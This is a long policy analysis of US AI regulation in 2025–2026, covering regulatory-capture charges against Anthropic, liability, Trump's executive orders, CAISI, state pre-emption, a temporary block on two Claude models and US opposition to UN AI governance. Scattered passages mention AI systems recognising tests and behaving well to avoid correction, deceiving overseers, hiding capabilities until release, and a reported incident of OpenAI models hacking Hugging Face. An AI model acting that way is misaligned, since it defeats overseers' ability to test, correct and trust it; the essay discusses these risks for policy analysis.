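The columnist Erick Erickson made this argument in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He argues that an audit is a fixed cost, which a large company can absorb easily but a startup cannot. If the government ties approval to the size of a model, he predicts, established developers will get through and new ones will not. He also expects the officials running the process to get their expert advice from nonprofits that have the same donors as the companies. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US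 airline regulator, which approved no new major long-distance airline in 40 years. Erickson disclosed that Claude, Anthropic's model, had written nearly all of the column, so its figures on donors and social media deserve checking, but the argument about fixed costs does not depend on them.

Open models are a large part of the dispute. Anyone who downloads one can change it, and its developer cannot take it back, so it may fail a test that a closed model passes. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that policy had to catch up with AI's rapid advance. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, criticized him for wanting the federal government to be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. It compared this to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic ones. Open models are often free and compete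 directly with what Anthropic sells.

David Sacks, who was the White House AI czar until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers, has made the charge repeatedly. In August he accused Amodei of pursuing regulatory capture (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development in September, and that Amodei asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation between the companies. They would need the government's protection because antitrust law generally stops competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

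Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down whenever they liked. In a post quoted in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he wrote that they could avoid superintelligence simply by agreeing "not to build it". He said they should stop pretending that antitrust law was in the way "so you can form a cartel", and stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability. He also questioned the independence of METR, an AI evaluation organisation that Amodei had named as a possible outside inspector. He told CBS News that worry about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

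Vance returned to the subject the same week, saying he felt "a little bit weird" about frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them" and calling it "a bit of a Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). IANS noted that he did not name a company or explain what he thought the companies would gain.

People with different politics share the suspicion. Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, warned that the rules it and OpenAI favour could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. He would presumably profit from one, which makes him a more credible witness than a competitor. From the left, *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*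 (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse but still proposed a way to hold safety talks.

### How far the replies succeed

The main reply is that rules with high thresholds fall on the companies that ask for them. A post defending Anthropic, which The Code archived, says the company tries to design proposals that slow frontier developers and help smaller competitors. Its examples are SB 53's $500 million threshold and a testing process that would be stricter for frontier models than for less advanced ones. Anthropic's preferred slowdown would slow progress on the leading models and leave others free to catch up.

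This answers the claim about startups well and also weakens the cartel charge. Companies that slow down while challengers carry on will lose their lead, so the plan protects them only if it also binds the challengers. It is therefore important to check who any proposal covers.

The reply is less convincing for rivals above the threshold, because a rule that exempts every startup can still favour one large company over another. A large company that publishes open models could have well over $500 million in revenue and find a testing regime much harder to satisfy than Anthropic would.

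Large developers disagree about which safety rules they want. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic was at odds with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal that would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. If such rules simply protected incumbents, the incumbents would probably all support them. Anthropic may still be acting out of self-interest, but the split weakens the claim that the industry is plotting together.

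Fortune replied to Sacks that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but an industry can thrive and still have fewer competitors than it would have had without the regulation. Airlines carried more and more passengers during those 40 years, but no new trunk carrier entered the market.

Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily is also hard for a company to follow alone, because it may lose customers to a competitor that does not slow down, even if both would prefer a slower pace. Lawfare reads Amodei as supporting government intervention only for market failures of this kind, where companies face a collective action problem. Sacks could answer that two or three companies are enough to solve the problem among themselves, but antitrust law makes such agreements risky.

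A company's motives for supporting a rule are also weaker evidence of the rule's merit than either side tends to assume. Anthropic could profit from a rule that is needed, or sincerely support one that does no good. Suspicion of the companies is a reason to have independent people write the rule, set the threshold and choose the evaluators. Noah, Hanley and Rao share much of Sacks's distrust of the companies but still want oversight.

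### Liability as the alternative

Sacks would rather rely on product liability and market pressure than on an approval process. Under product liability, people harmed by a defective product can recover damages from its producer. Erickson argues for this approach on the grounds that liability grows with the harm a product does, while an audit costs a small firm as much as a large one. Liability also does not require officials to decide in advance which models are dangerous.

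Liability is also a form of regulation, and the EU, which Vance treated as a warning, is extending it. Constantin noted that from 9 December 2026, EU rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, which means that the producer of a defective product pays even if it was not careless. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warned that strict liability might not work for AI, could curtail open-source development and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Critics of Amodei's tests raise the same worry about open models. A large company can also survive a lawsuit that would bankrupt a small one, so Sacks's alternative may also favor incumbents.

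Liability works best for harms that are moderate and fairly common. A company can't pay out more than it is worth, so a developer has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Compensation also comes after the harm, so it is of little use if the harm is permanent. People who expect ordinary product failures may therefore find liability adequate, but those who think loss of control is a realistic danger have good reason to doubt that it is enough.

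### What holds whatever one believes about control

Several parts of the economic case do not depend on whether people can control advanced AI. Broad rules with high fixed costs probably do reduce the number of new companies and products. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous should want to avoid that too, because paperwork for a small firm's harmless product makes nobody safer. A country that regulates alone may lose investment to its neighbours. Governments should also be wary of rules that large companies help to write. This wariness arguably matters more if AI is dangerous, since an evaluator too close to a developer could miss a real threat.

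Whether safety rules are worth their cost also depends on what they prevent. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion a year and losing control of an AI system would do $10 trillion of damage. The rule would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of losing control by 0.1 percentage points. These numbers are illustrative, and some experts would insist on a much larger figure for the damage, which would make the required reduction far smaller. Vance argued that the cost of safety rules is high, but he did not discuss how much they reduce the risk. To reject them as not worth their cost, he would also need to show that this reduction is small.

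He might not have to show that AI is controllable, because a rule could fail to reduce the risk. The tests could miss dangerous behaviour, or developers in other countries could ignore the rule. Even someone who expected a disaster would then have little reason to give up competitiveness for it.

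## American AI policy after Paris: what was removed, kept and brought back

Between January 2025 and October 2026, President Trump cancelled Joe Biden's reporting requirement for frontier developers, tried to stop the states from regulating AI, and then began to bring back government review of new models. His officials also blocked two models for about two weeks. He did nearly all of this without Congress, mainly through executive orders, which can tell federal agencies how to use powers that Congress has already given them. An executive order cannot create new powers, and the next president can revoke it.

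| Date | Measure | Legal form | Effect on AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Revocation of Biden's order | Executive order | Ended the duty to report large training runs |
| 23 January 2025 | Order 14179 | Executive order | None directly; agencies had to undo Biden's policies |
| 3 June 2025 | AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | Commerce Department decision | Testing stayed voluntary |
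| 1 July 2025 | Senate removes a ban on state AI laws | Vote on a budget bill | State laws stayed in force |
| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Recommendations to agencies | None until agencies acted |
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Executive order | None directly; aimed at the states |
| 2 June 2026 | Order on frontier models and cybersecurity | Executive order | Voluntary review before release |
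| June 2026 | Block on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Export controls | Two Anthropic models blocked for about two weeks |
| 29 September 2026 | Company accord | Voluntary pledge | A promise to follow safety protocols |

### The January orders

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it 59th among 78 cancelled orders and memoranda. Trump introduced the list with complaints about diversity programmes, open borders and climate policy, and gave no reason specific to AI.

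People often credit the revocation of Biden's order to Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later. Trump himself did this in a later order, although he had told the Speaker of the House in March 2025 that the order of 20 January had revoked it. Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dealt with what agencies had done under Biden's order. Trump told three senior advisers to review all of it, and agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of "America's global AI dominance". Where that took time, they had to grant every exemption that existing rules allowed. Trump also asked for an action plan within 180 days.

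Trump did not argue in either order that the dangers Biden had listed were small or that reporting on them was useless. In Order 14179, the word "safe" appears only in the title of Biden's order, and the only fault Trump wanted to keep out of AI systems was "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The orders are good evidence of what the administration wanted to remove, but almost no evidence of what it thought about the risk of losing control of AI.

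### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained about "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

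This was an odd thing to say about the institute, which had no power to limit anyone. Mike Masnick recalled in Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed under Biden to give the institute early access to their models for some basic tests, with no enforcement.

Lutnick kept the practice of voluntary agreements with developers. Under the Department of Commerce's published mandate, CAISI makes these agreements, tests developers' models for capabilities that may threaten national security, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It also compares American models with adversaries' models and checks foreign models for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system.

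The tests are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control is not on that list, though "such as" leaves room for it. A tester can demonstrate that a model gives useful help with a nerve agent by asking it for help. Demonstrating that a model would resist correction is much harder, because the model may recognise the test and behave well. A centre that waits for a demonstration will therefore probably address loss of control last.

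Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from reducing long-term risk to promoting speed and competitiveness.

CAISI kept the AI Safety Institute's testing work and stayed inside the same standards agency, NIST. But the institute had begun as part of an international effort to test models and share the findings, and Lutnick gave CAISI a different job abroad, which was to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

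### The AI Action Plan

The administration launched its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025 with a live podcast in Washington. JD Vance told the audience that "if we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders", according to Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, had produced the plan with Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist. The 28-page plan contained more than 90 recommendations under three pillars: faster innovation, more AI infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security.

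The AI Action Plan was a list of recommended actions for federal agencies. It had no legal force of its own, so nothing changed until an agency carried one out. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, was enthusiastic about several of the recommendations but also wrote that the plan's value depended on agencies carrying them out.

The plan, available as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), begins with deregulatory steps. The White House science office would ask businesses which federal rules were holding AI back, and the budget office would work with agencies to repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" it. NIST would remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk. Officials would also review the investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, had opened under Biden, to make sure they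 did not rest on "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". This is slightly at odds with Sacks's later view that liability is a better safeguard than an approval process, though he could reply that he meant lawsuits by people harmed by a product, rather than action by a regulator.

The plan contained more safety work than its launch suggested. CAISI would lead tests, together with developers, of whether frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. More than a dozen of the recommendations mention CAISI, so the administration evidently meant to keep it active. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, would start a programme to work out why models produce particular outputs, keep AI systems under control, and make them resist deliberate attempts to fool them. The plan justified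 this programme on the grounds that the military could not fully use systems it could not predict, and acknowledged that frontier models were poorly understood.

America's AI Action Plan recommended some mandatory measures. Every institution with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check customers, with "enforcement mechanisms" for this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The plan also recommended tighter enforcement of export controls on advanced AI chips, possibly using features that reveal a chip's location, and new controls on parts for chipmaking machines.

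The administration was therefore willing to impose safety rules on biology labs, DNA suppliers and chip exporters, even rules that cost businesses money, but it wanted to keep tests voluntary for the developers of frontier models. A reasonable argument for this is that a dangerous pathogen has to be physically made somewhere, so screening DNA orders can stop an attack whichever model the attacker used. But screening does nothing about dangers that don't involve a laboratory, such as a cyberattack or an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

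### The attempt to stop state laws

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption, and Congress can use it to remove state rules on a subject. In 2025 Republicans tried to do this for AI through Trump's budget bill. The House passed the bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation (The Markup, *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill*, 2025).

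*Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that lawmakers softened the ban so that only states that held back from regulating AI would get federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws was slowing American firms in their competition with China. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told Senator Ted Cruz that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". But most Republican governors opposed the measure, as did a group of parents whose children had died because of online harms.

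To rescue the moratorium, Cruz offered a compromise that would shorten it to five years and exempt some laws, including those that protect children or stop AI from copying musicians' voices. Critics said the exemption would not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had negotiated the compromise with Cruz, backed out and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it after four in the morning on 1 July, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina casting the only vote against.

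The vote count makes opposition to the moratorium look bigger than it was. Cruz himself voted to delete it after his deal collapsed, and one of its critics said that only hours earlier it had seemed likely to survive. AI safety advocates had called the moratorium a gift to an industry that wanted to avoid accountability, but the senators who defeated it talked mostly about children, performers, deepfakes, jobs and the rights of states rather than frontier AI.

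In the Action Plan, three weeks later, the administration proposed to limit AI funding for states with burdensome rules, but it also promised not to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". In December 2025 Trump went much further in an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Federal Register (2025) published on the 16th. He argued that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for startups, that some state laws regulate business beyond the state's borders, and that some states were forcing developers to build ideological bias into models. On the last point, he singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination".

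A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump used lawsuits, money and federal agencies:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose part of their federal broadband money, and agencies had to consider withholding other grants from states that would not promise to stop enforcing such laws.
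- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national standard for what developers must report about their models, which would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when a state law that makes developers change a model's "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deceiving consumers.

Trump also asked two advisers to draft a law for Congress that would pre-empt state rules. The draft had to leave certain state laws alone, including those on child safety and on how states buy and use AI. These exemptions apply only to the draft, so nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child safety law.

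The word "safety" appears once in the order, in the exemption for children. The order does not exempt laws on catastrophic risk, such as SB 53, California's disclosure law for large developers. The Commerce Department had to list any law that unconstitutionally forces developers to disclose information, but it is up to the courts to decide whether SB 53 does so. The proposed national reporting standard might replace state disclosure duties with a strong federal one or with something much weaker.

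By June 2026, the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the Colorado law, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Members of both parties had proposed a draft bill that would set national rules and temporarily suspend some state laws. Meanwhile, New York and California had kept passing laws for frontier models.

The complaint about fifty sets of rules is a good one, and people who worry about frontier AI could easily share it. A model reaches every state at once, so it makes little sense for each state to test it separately. But this supports removing the state rules only if a single national rule replaces them, and as of September 2026 Congress had not seriously attempted a comprehensive AI law.

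### Government review comes back

In early May 2026 the New York Times reported that officials were discussing an executive order on the oversight of new models. One option was "a formal government review process", perhaps run by the National Security Agency and other intelligence and cybersecurity offices. Masnick, who quoted the report in Techdirt, thought this would be stricter than anything Biden had done. He pointed out that the investor Marc Andreessen had compared Biden's light approach to tyranny and had backed Trump partly to escape it. But Masnick treated the plan as more settled than it was, since the review was only one of several options.

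Trump was due to sign an AI executive order on 21 May but pulled out a few hours beforehand. Sacks had reportedly raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump said he did not "want to do anything that's going to get in the way" of America's lead in AI, according to binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

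Trump signed an order in private on 2 June. BGR called it a scaled-back version of the May draft. But Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the order was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May, one day after the cancelled signing. If that was the draft Trump had turned down, he changed very little before signing it. Politico may instead have obtained a version that officials had already scaled back.

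The order works mainly through a voluntary review. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber operations, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Cameron (2026) explains in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* that the developer of such a model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before release.

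Trump stated in the order that it created no authority to require licences, permits or clearance for AI models (Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*). He also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal laws (Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026)).

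Cameron's "drastically" fairly describes the change in attitude. The administration that had abolished Biden's reporting duty now wanted to see the most capable models before the public did. The legal change was small, because Trump only asked for access, whereas Biden had required developers to report their training plans and test results. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), described the order as the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. That seems to overlook CAISI, which for a year had had a mandate to make voluntary testing agreements. The new elements were the intelligence agencies, the secret benchmark and the fixed period.

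The review also applies only to "covered" models, which are defined by their skill in cyber operations, so a model that was unusually good at deceiving its overseers but mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The International AI Safety Report listed the ability to break into computers among the skills an AI system would need to escape control, so a test for that skill gives some warning of both cyberattacks and loss of control.

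OpenAI said within days that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). The administration finished the detailed framework at the start of August, which a White House official confirmed without revealing its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). By October the Commerce Department had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, anonymous sources told Curi (2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*).

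### The block on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In the same month that Trump said he had no power to license AI models, his administration stopped Anthropic from offering Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Officials feared that users could get around the safeguards meant to keep the models from helping with cyberattacks. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, writes that the White House banned both for "a couple of weeks" and had to rely on export control law because the United States has no safety laws specific to AI.

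Export controls restrict sending sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. They can cover foreign nationals inside the United States as well as customers abroad. A company with millions of online users cannot easily check each user's nationality, which may be why a limit on exports worked so much like a ban.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a national security review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic announced that it would start restoring access the next day (The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*).

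The episode did not contradict Trump's order legally, because he had disclaimed a licensing power only under that order, and the Commerce Department's power over exports comes from older legislation. But it makes it hard to describe American policy as hands-off. Without any new law, Trump's officials stopped two releases, which Biden's order had not allowed officials to do.

It also gives developers a strong reason to accept a voluntary review, because they know the same government can block their products. Ropes & Gray had already warned in early June that the framework might have "mandatory implications".

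The reported fear behind the block was that people would misuse a model whose safeguards had failed. This is much closer to the "wrong hands" Vance described in Paris than to loss of control, and the block does not show that the administration had come to believe in the latter risk.

### The September accord and the task force

Trump rejected the AI companies' calls for a slowdown, and on 29 September 2026 he invited technology executives to lunch at the White House to sign a voluntary safety pact. He called the 308-word pact "almost a constitution". The companies promised to observe safety protocols and to have teams of their own staff check how they were doing, but officials gave no details of how this should work, according to the Associated Press report *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (ABC News, 2026).

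The Seoul commitments went further, since they included a promise to stop if a company could not reduce a model's risks enough. The Associated Press described no similar promise in the White House text. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said the accord was "no substitute for hard law" and left companies a lot of freedom.

Officials think self-policing might work because securities law puts pressure on companies that rivals traditional oversight. One of them, Scott Kupor, a former Silicon Valley figure who runs the federal personnel office, told Curi that outside audits and direct reports to company boards have serious consequences under that law. Investors can sue a company that falsely assures them it follows certain safety procedures.

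This pressure is real, particularly for companies preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic and OpenAI were. But securities law punishes misleading statements, so a company that honestly told investors its safeguards were weak would be fairly safe under it, however dangerous its models were. The law also protects shareholders, and most of the people a failed AI system could hurt own no shares in the company.

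Kupor also co-chairs a new task force on "super intelligence," the administration's preferred term for AI. Trump gave it 120 days, until around the end of January 2027, to recommend a policy. According to Curi, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews, while Sacks and Emil Michael of the Pentagon worry that new rules would slow development or reduce competition. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and new AI czar, is supposed to hold the group together.

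Kupor denied that there was any "daylight" between the president and his advisers on the need to win. They may well share that goal, but the camps disagree about whether government review gets in the way of it. Trump himself seems not to have settled the question, since he refused to sign an order in May and signed a very similar one in June. Kupor said the task force might divide AI regulation among existing agencies, although he thought it was too early to know.

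### Power over models without general rules

Over these two years the administration consistently refused general rules for frontier developers, whether they came from Biden, the states or the companies themselves. It also kept, and eventually used, the power to deal with particular models. Trump put this approach bluntly in September, when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

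Kupor told Curi that the worst mistake would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory scheme on it that has unintended consequences. On this view, rigid legislation would be out of date almost as soon as it passed.

He has a point. Biden's reporting duty depended on how much computing went into a model, and a fixed threshold becomes a worse guide as developers learn to build more capable models with less computing. Even Robinson, who wants hard law, said that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks", and Congress takes far longer to amend a statute.

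But Kupor's argument supports flexible rules better than it supports having no rules, because a statute can leave out the details that go out of date. Congress could require developers to submit their most capable models for testing and let an agency decide which models count and revise that decision over time. Trump's own June order works roughly this way, with three agencies setting the threshold and maintaining the benchmark.

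According to Constantin, the AI executives who had complained to Politico about Trump's ad hoc interventions were reacting to the block on Anthropic's models and to the government's management of the release of OpenAI's latest model. They wanted the predictability of a formal framework. A company can plan around a review that ends after 30 days, but not around a block that arrives without warning and lasts until officials are satisfied. These executives have an obvious interest in fewer surprises, but they had also supported Trump because he promised to leave AI alone, which makes them unlikely advocates of regulation.

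Discretion also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials are using their power well. The benchmark is classified and the administration did not publish the August framework, so there is no public standard for judging whether Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were too dangerous in mid-June or safe enough by June 30. Techdirt notes that the administration had clashed with Anthropic earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the June block was a punishment, but a published rule that applied to every developer would have made that possibility much easier to exclude.

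Kupor's argument is about how fast rules become outdated, so someone could accept it whatever they believed about loss of control. But his alternative, in which officials deal with each model as it comes, does depend on control, because officials must notice a danger in time and somebody must still be able to withdraw the model. Both conditions held in June 2026, when the government had a specific worry about two models that ran on one company's computers, and the company was able to stop when told to. The same approach would fail against an open model that thousands of people had already downloaded, or against a system that hid what it could do until after its release.

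## American opposition to global AI governance at the UN, in New Delhi and with China

Abroad, much as at home, the Trump administration refused general rules but made specific arrangements when it saw a use for them. From September 2025, American officials repeatedly rejected global governance of AI, meaning rules or oversight set through international bodies. In the same period, they proposed an international effort against biological weapons, signed a summit declaration in New Delhi, and agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents.

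### Kratsios at the Security Council

On 24 September 2025, the UN Security Council debated AI, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, spoke for the United States. He said that his government totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI, as Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, quotes him. (The UN's automatic transcript has "centralized control in global governance", which would be a narrower refusal. Five months later in New Delhi, he rejected global governance without mentioning centralised control in the same sentence.)

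The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) reproduces his reasons. He said a flourishing future with AI would come from free and dutiful citizens, statesmen who cooperate prudently, and "the independence and sovereignty of nations", rather than from "bureaucratic management". He argued that broad overregulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He also called "social equity, climate catastrophism and so-called existential risk" ideological fixations that endanger progress.

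The sovereignty argument is weaker for the United States than for almost any other country. General Assembly resolutions on subjects like AI are not binding, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. The Security Council can impose obligations on every member, but the United States can veto them. The UN therefore could not impose AI rules on Americans without their government's consent. The government could still lose influence if many countries adopted rules that began in a UN discussion. American companies would have to follow those rules in those markets, and American diplomats would have had only one voice among 193 in shaping them.

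His worry about tyranny is more interesting because it would hold even if advanced AI were extremely dangerous. An agency that could approve or forbid models everywhere would be very useful to any government that wanted to control what people read or build, and governments that censor their own citizens would help to run it. People who want strong international controls need an answer to this, such as limits on what the agency may look at. But the argument applies to an agency with real power, which nobody had given the UN.

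Vice President JD Vance had not discussed loss of control in Paris, and neither had President Trump's orders, but Kratsios mentioned the most extreme version of the risk, existential risk, and dismissed it. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* takes this as a sign that scepticism about large-scale risks was one reason for the American position, which seems right. In calling the belief an ideological fixation, however, Kratsios was making a claim about the people who hold it. He did not say how likely he thought such a disaster was, or why.

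Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, had just made the opposite case to the same meeting. He said scientists did not know how to design AI that would always follow instructions. If capabilities kept growing without scientific guarantees of safety, AI might come to operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control", and he said governments should plan for this even if the probability was small. He also said that agreements would have to be verifiable, because countries may not trust each other, and that researchers were working on hardware and software for this. Kratsios thanked Bengio but did not respond to these points.

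Kratsios accepted that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence, destabilise relations between states, and strengthen "systems of political control and social engineering". Like Vance in Paris, he was worried about who would use the technology, and he expected the users to remain in charge of it.

### Who agreed and who did not

CSIS describes the United States as alone in pushing back against UN work on AI that week. It was alone in rejecting that work broadly, but Russia's representative also doubted that such a general topic fitted the Security Council's mandate, and complained that Western states had too many seats. By contrast, Panama's foreign minister urgently called for an international regulatory framework, and Sierra Leone's wanted to limit the power of "a few countries and private companies", according to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It',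 Cautions Secretary-General*.

China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, supported a central role for the UN and said AI must remain under human control. In the same speech he condemned "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American export controls on chips and related technology. CSIS argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees governance through the UN as a way to weaken American leadership in AI and gain influence while Washington withdraws.

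The American suspicion that China uses safety talks for other purposes therefore had some basis. But China's stated concern about control may still have been sincere, since a government can want both safer AI and cheaper chips. If the United States was worried about Chinese influence over international bodies, staying away was an odd response. The administration's own AI Action Plan had recommended countering that influence, which is difficult to do without taking part.

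The new position also broke with Trump's first term. In 2019, his government endorsed the OECD's AI principles and welcomed similar ones at the G20, a group of large economies, and in 2020 it helped found the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum. None of these was binding. CSIS adds that American officials first explicitly rejected global governance seven months after they refused to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025.

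### What the UN panel and dialogue can do

The UN was setting up two bodies when Kratsios spoke. An advisory group had proposed both in September 2024, and governments committed to creating them at a UN summit that month. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations over their terms of reference. The General Assembly adopted the terms in August 2025, a month before Kratsios's speech, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records. The Assembly acted by consensus, so the United States let the resolution pass without a vote.

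The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess evidence about AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Its terms allow it to write reports that are relevant to policy but not to prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and others discuss subjects such as safe development, the lack of AI capacity in poorer countries, and how to make national rules compatible. It does not cover military AI. The UN General Assembly planned sessions in 2026 and 2027, the first in Geneva.

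Neither body can license a model, inspect a company, or fine anyone. UN Secretary-General António Guterres described them to the Security Council as tools to "connect science, policy and practice" and to give every country a seat at the table, a description that doesn't fit the term "centralized control."

The American objection rested only partly on a misreading of the terms. In the same speech, Guterres said governments "must build coherent global regulatory frameworks" and asked for a legally binding ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control. According to CSIS, the 2024 advisory group had intended the dialogue to work towards a multilateral framework for governing AI. Someone who opposed such a framework could reasonably oppose the first steps towards it, even if those steps were harmless in themselves.

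This argument is about where talks might lead, and it can be used against almost any international meeting. Its strength depends on how often UN discussions of a technology lead to rules that bind unwilling states. They can't produce rules for the United States without its consent, so the danger is again mostly about influence over other countries.

American opposition hardened when it came to appointing the panel. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to a United Nations meeting summary. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. The remaining 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, regretted that anyone had called for a vote.

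Lauren Lovelace of the American mission called the panel a "significant overreach" and said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", as WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The complaint about dictating applies even less to the panel than to the dialogue, because the panel's job is to summarise research. A stronger objection would be that its work duplicates the International AI Safety Report. Guterres answered that the panel would let every member state take part on an equal footing, "regardless of their technological capacity".

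On 21 September 2026, the panel released an advance version of a brief on AI agents, misalignment and the risk of losing human control. The brief used evidence from an incident that summer in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) describes the brief as warning of "a slight but real potential" for catastrophic and irreversible harm. This warning is hard to describe as an ideological fixation, because it is cautious about probability and based on a particular event.

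### The biological weapons proposal

The day before Kratsios addressed the Security Council in 2025, Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

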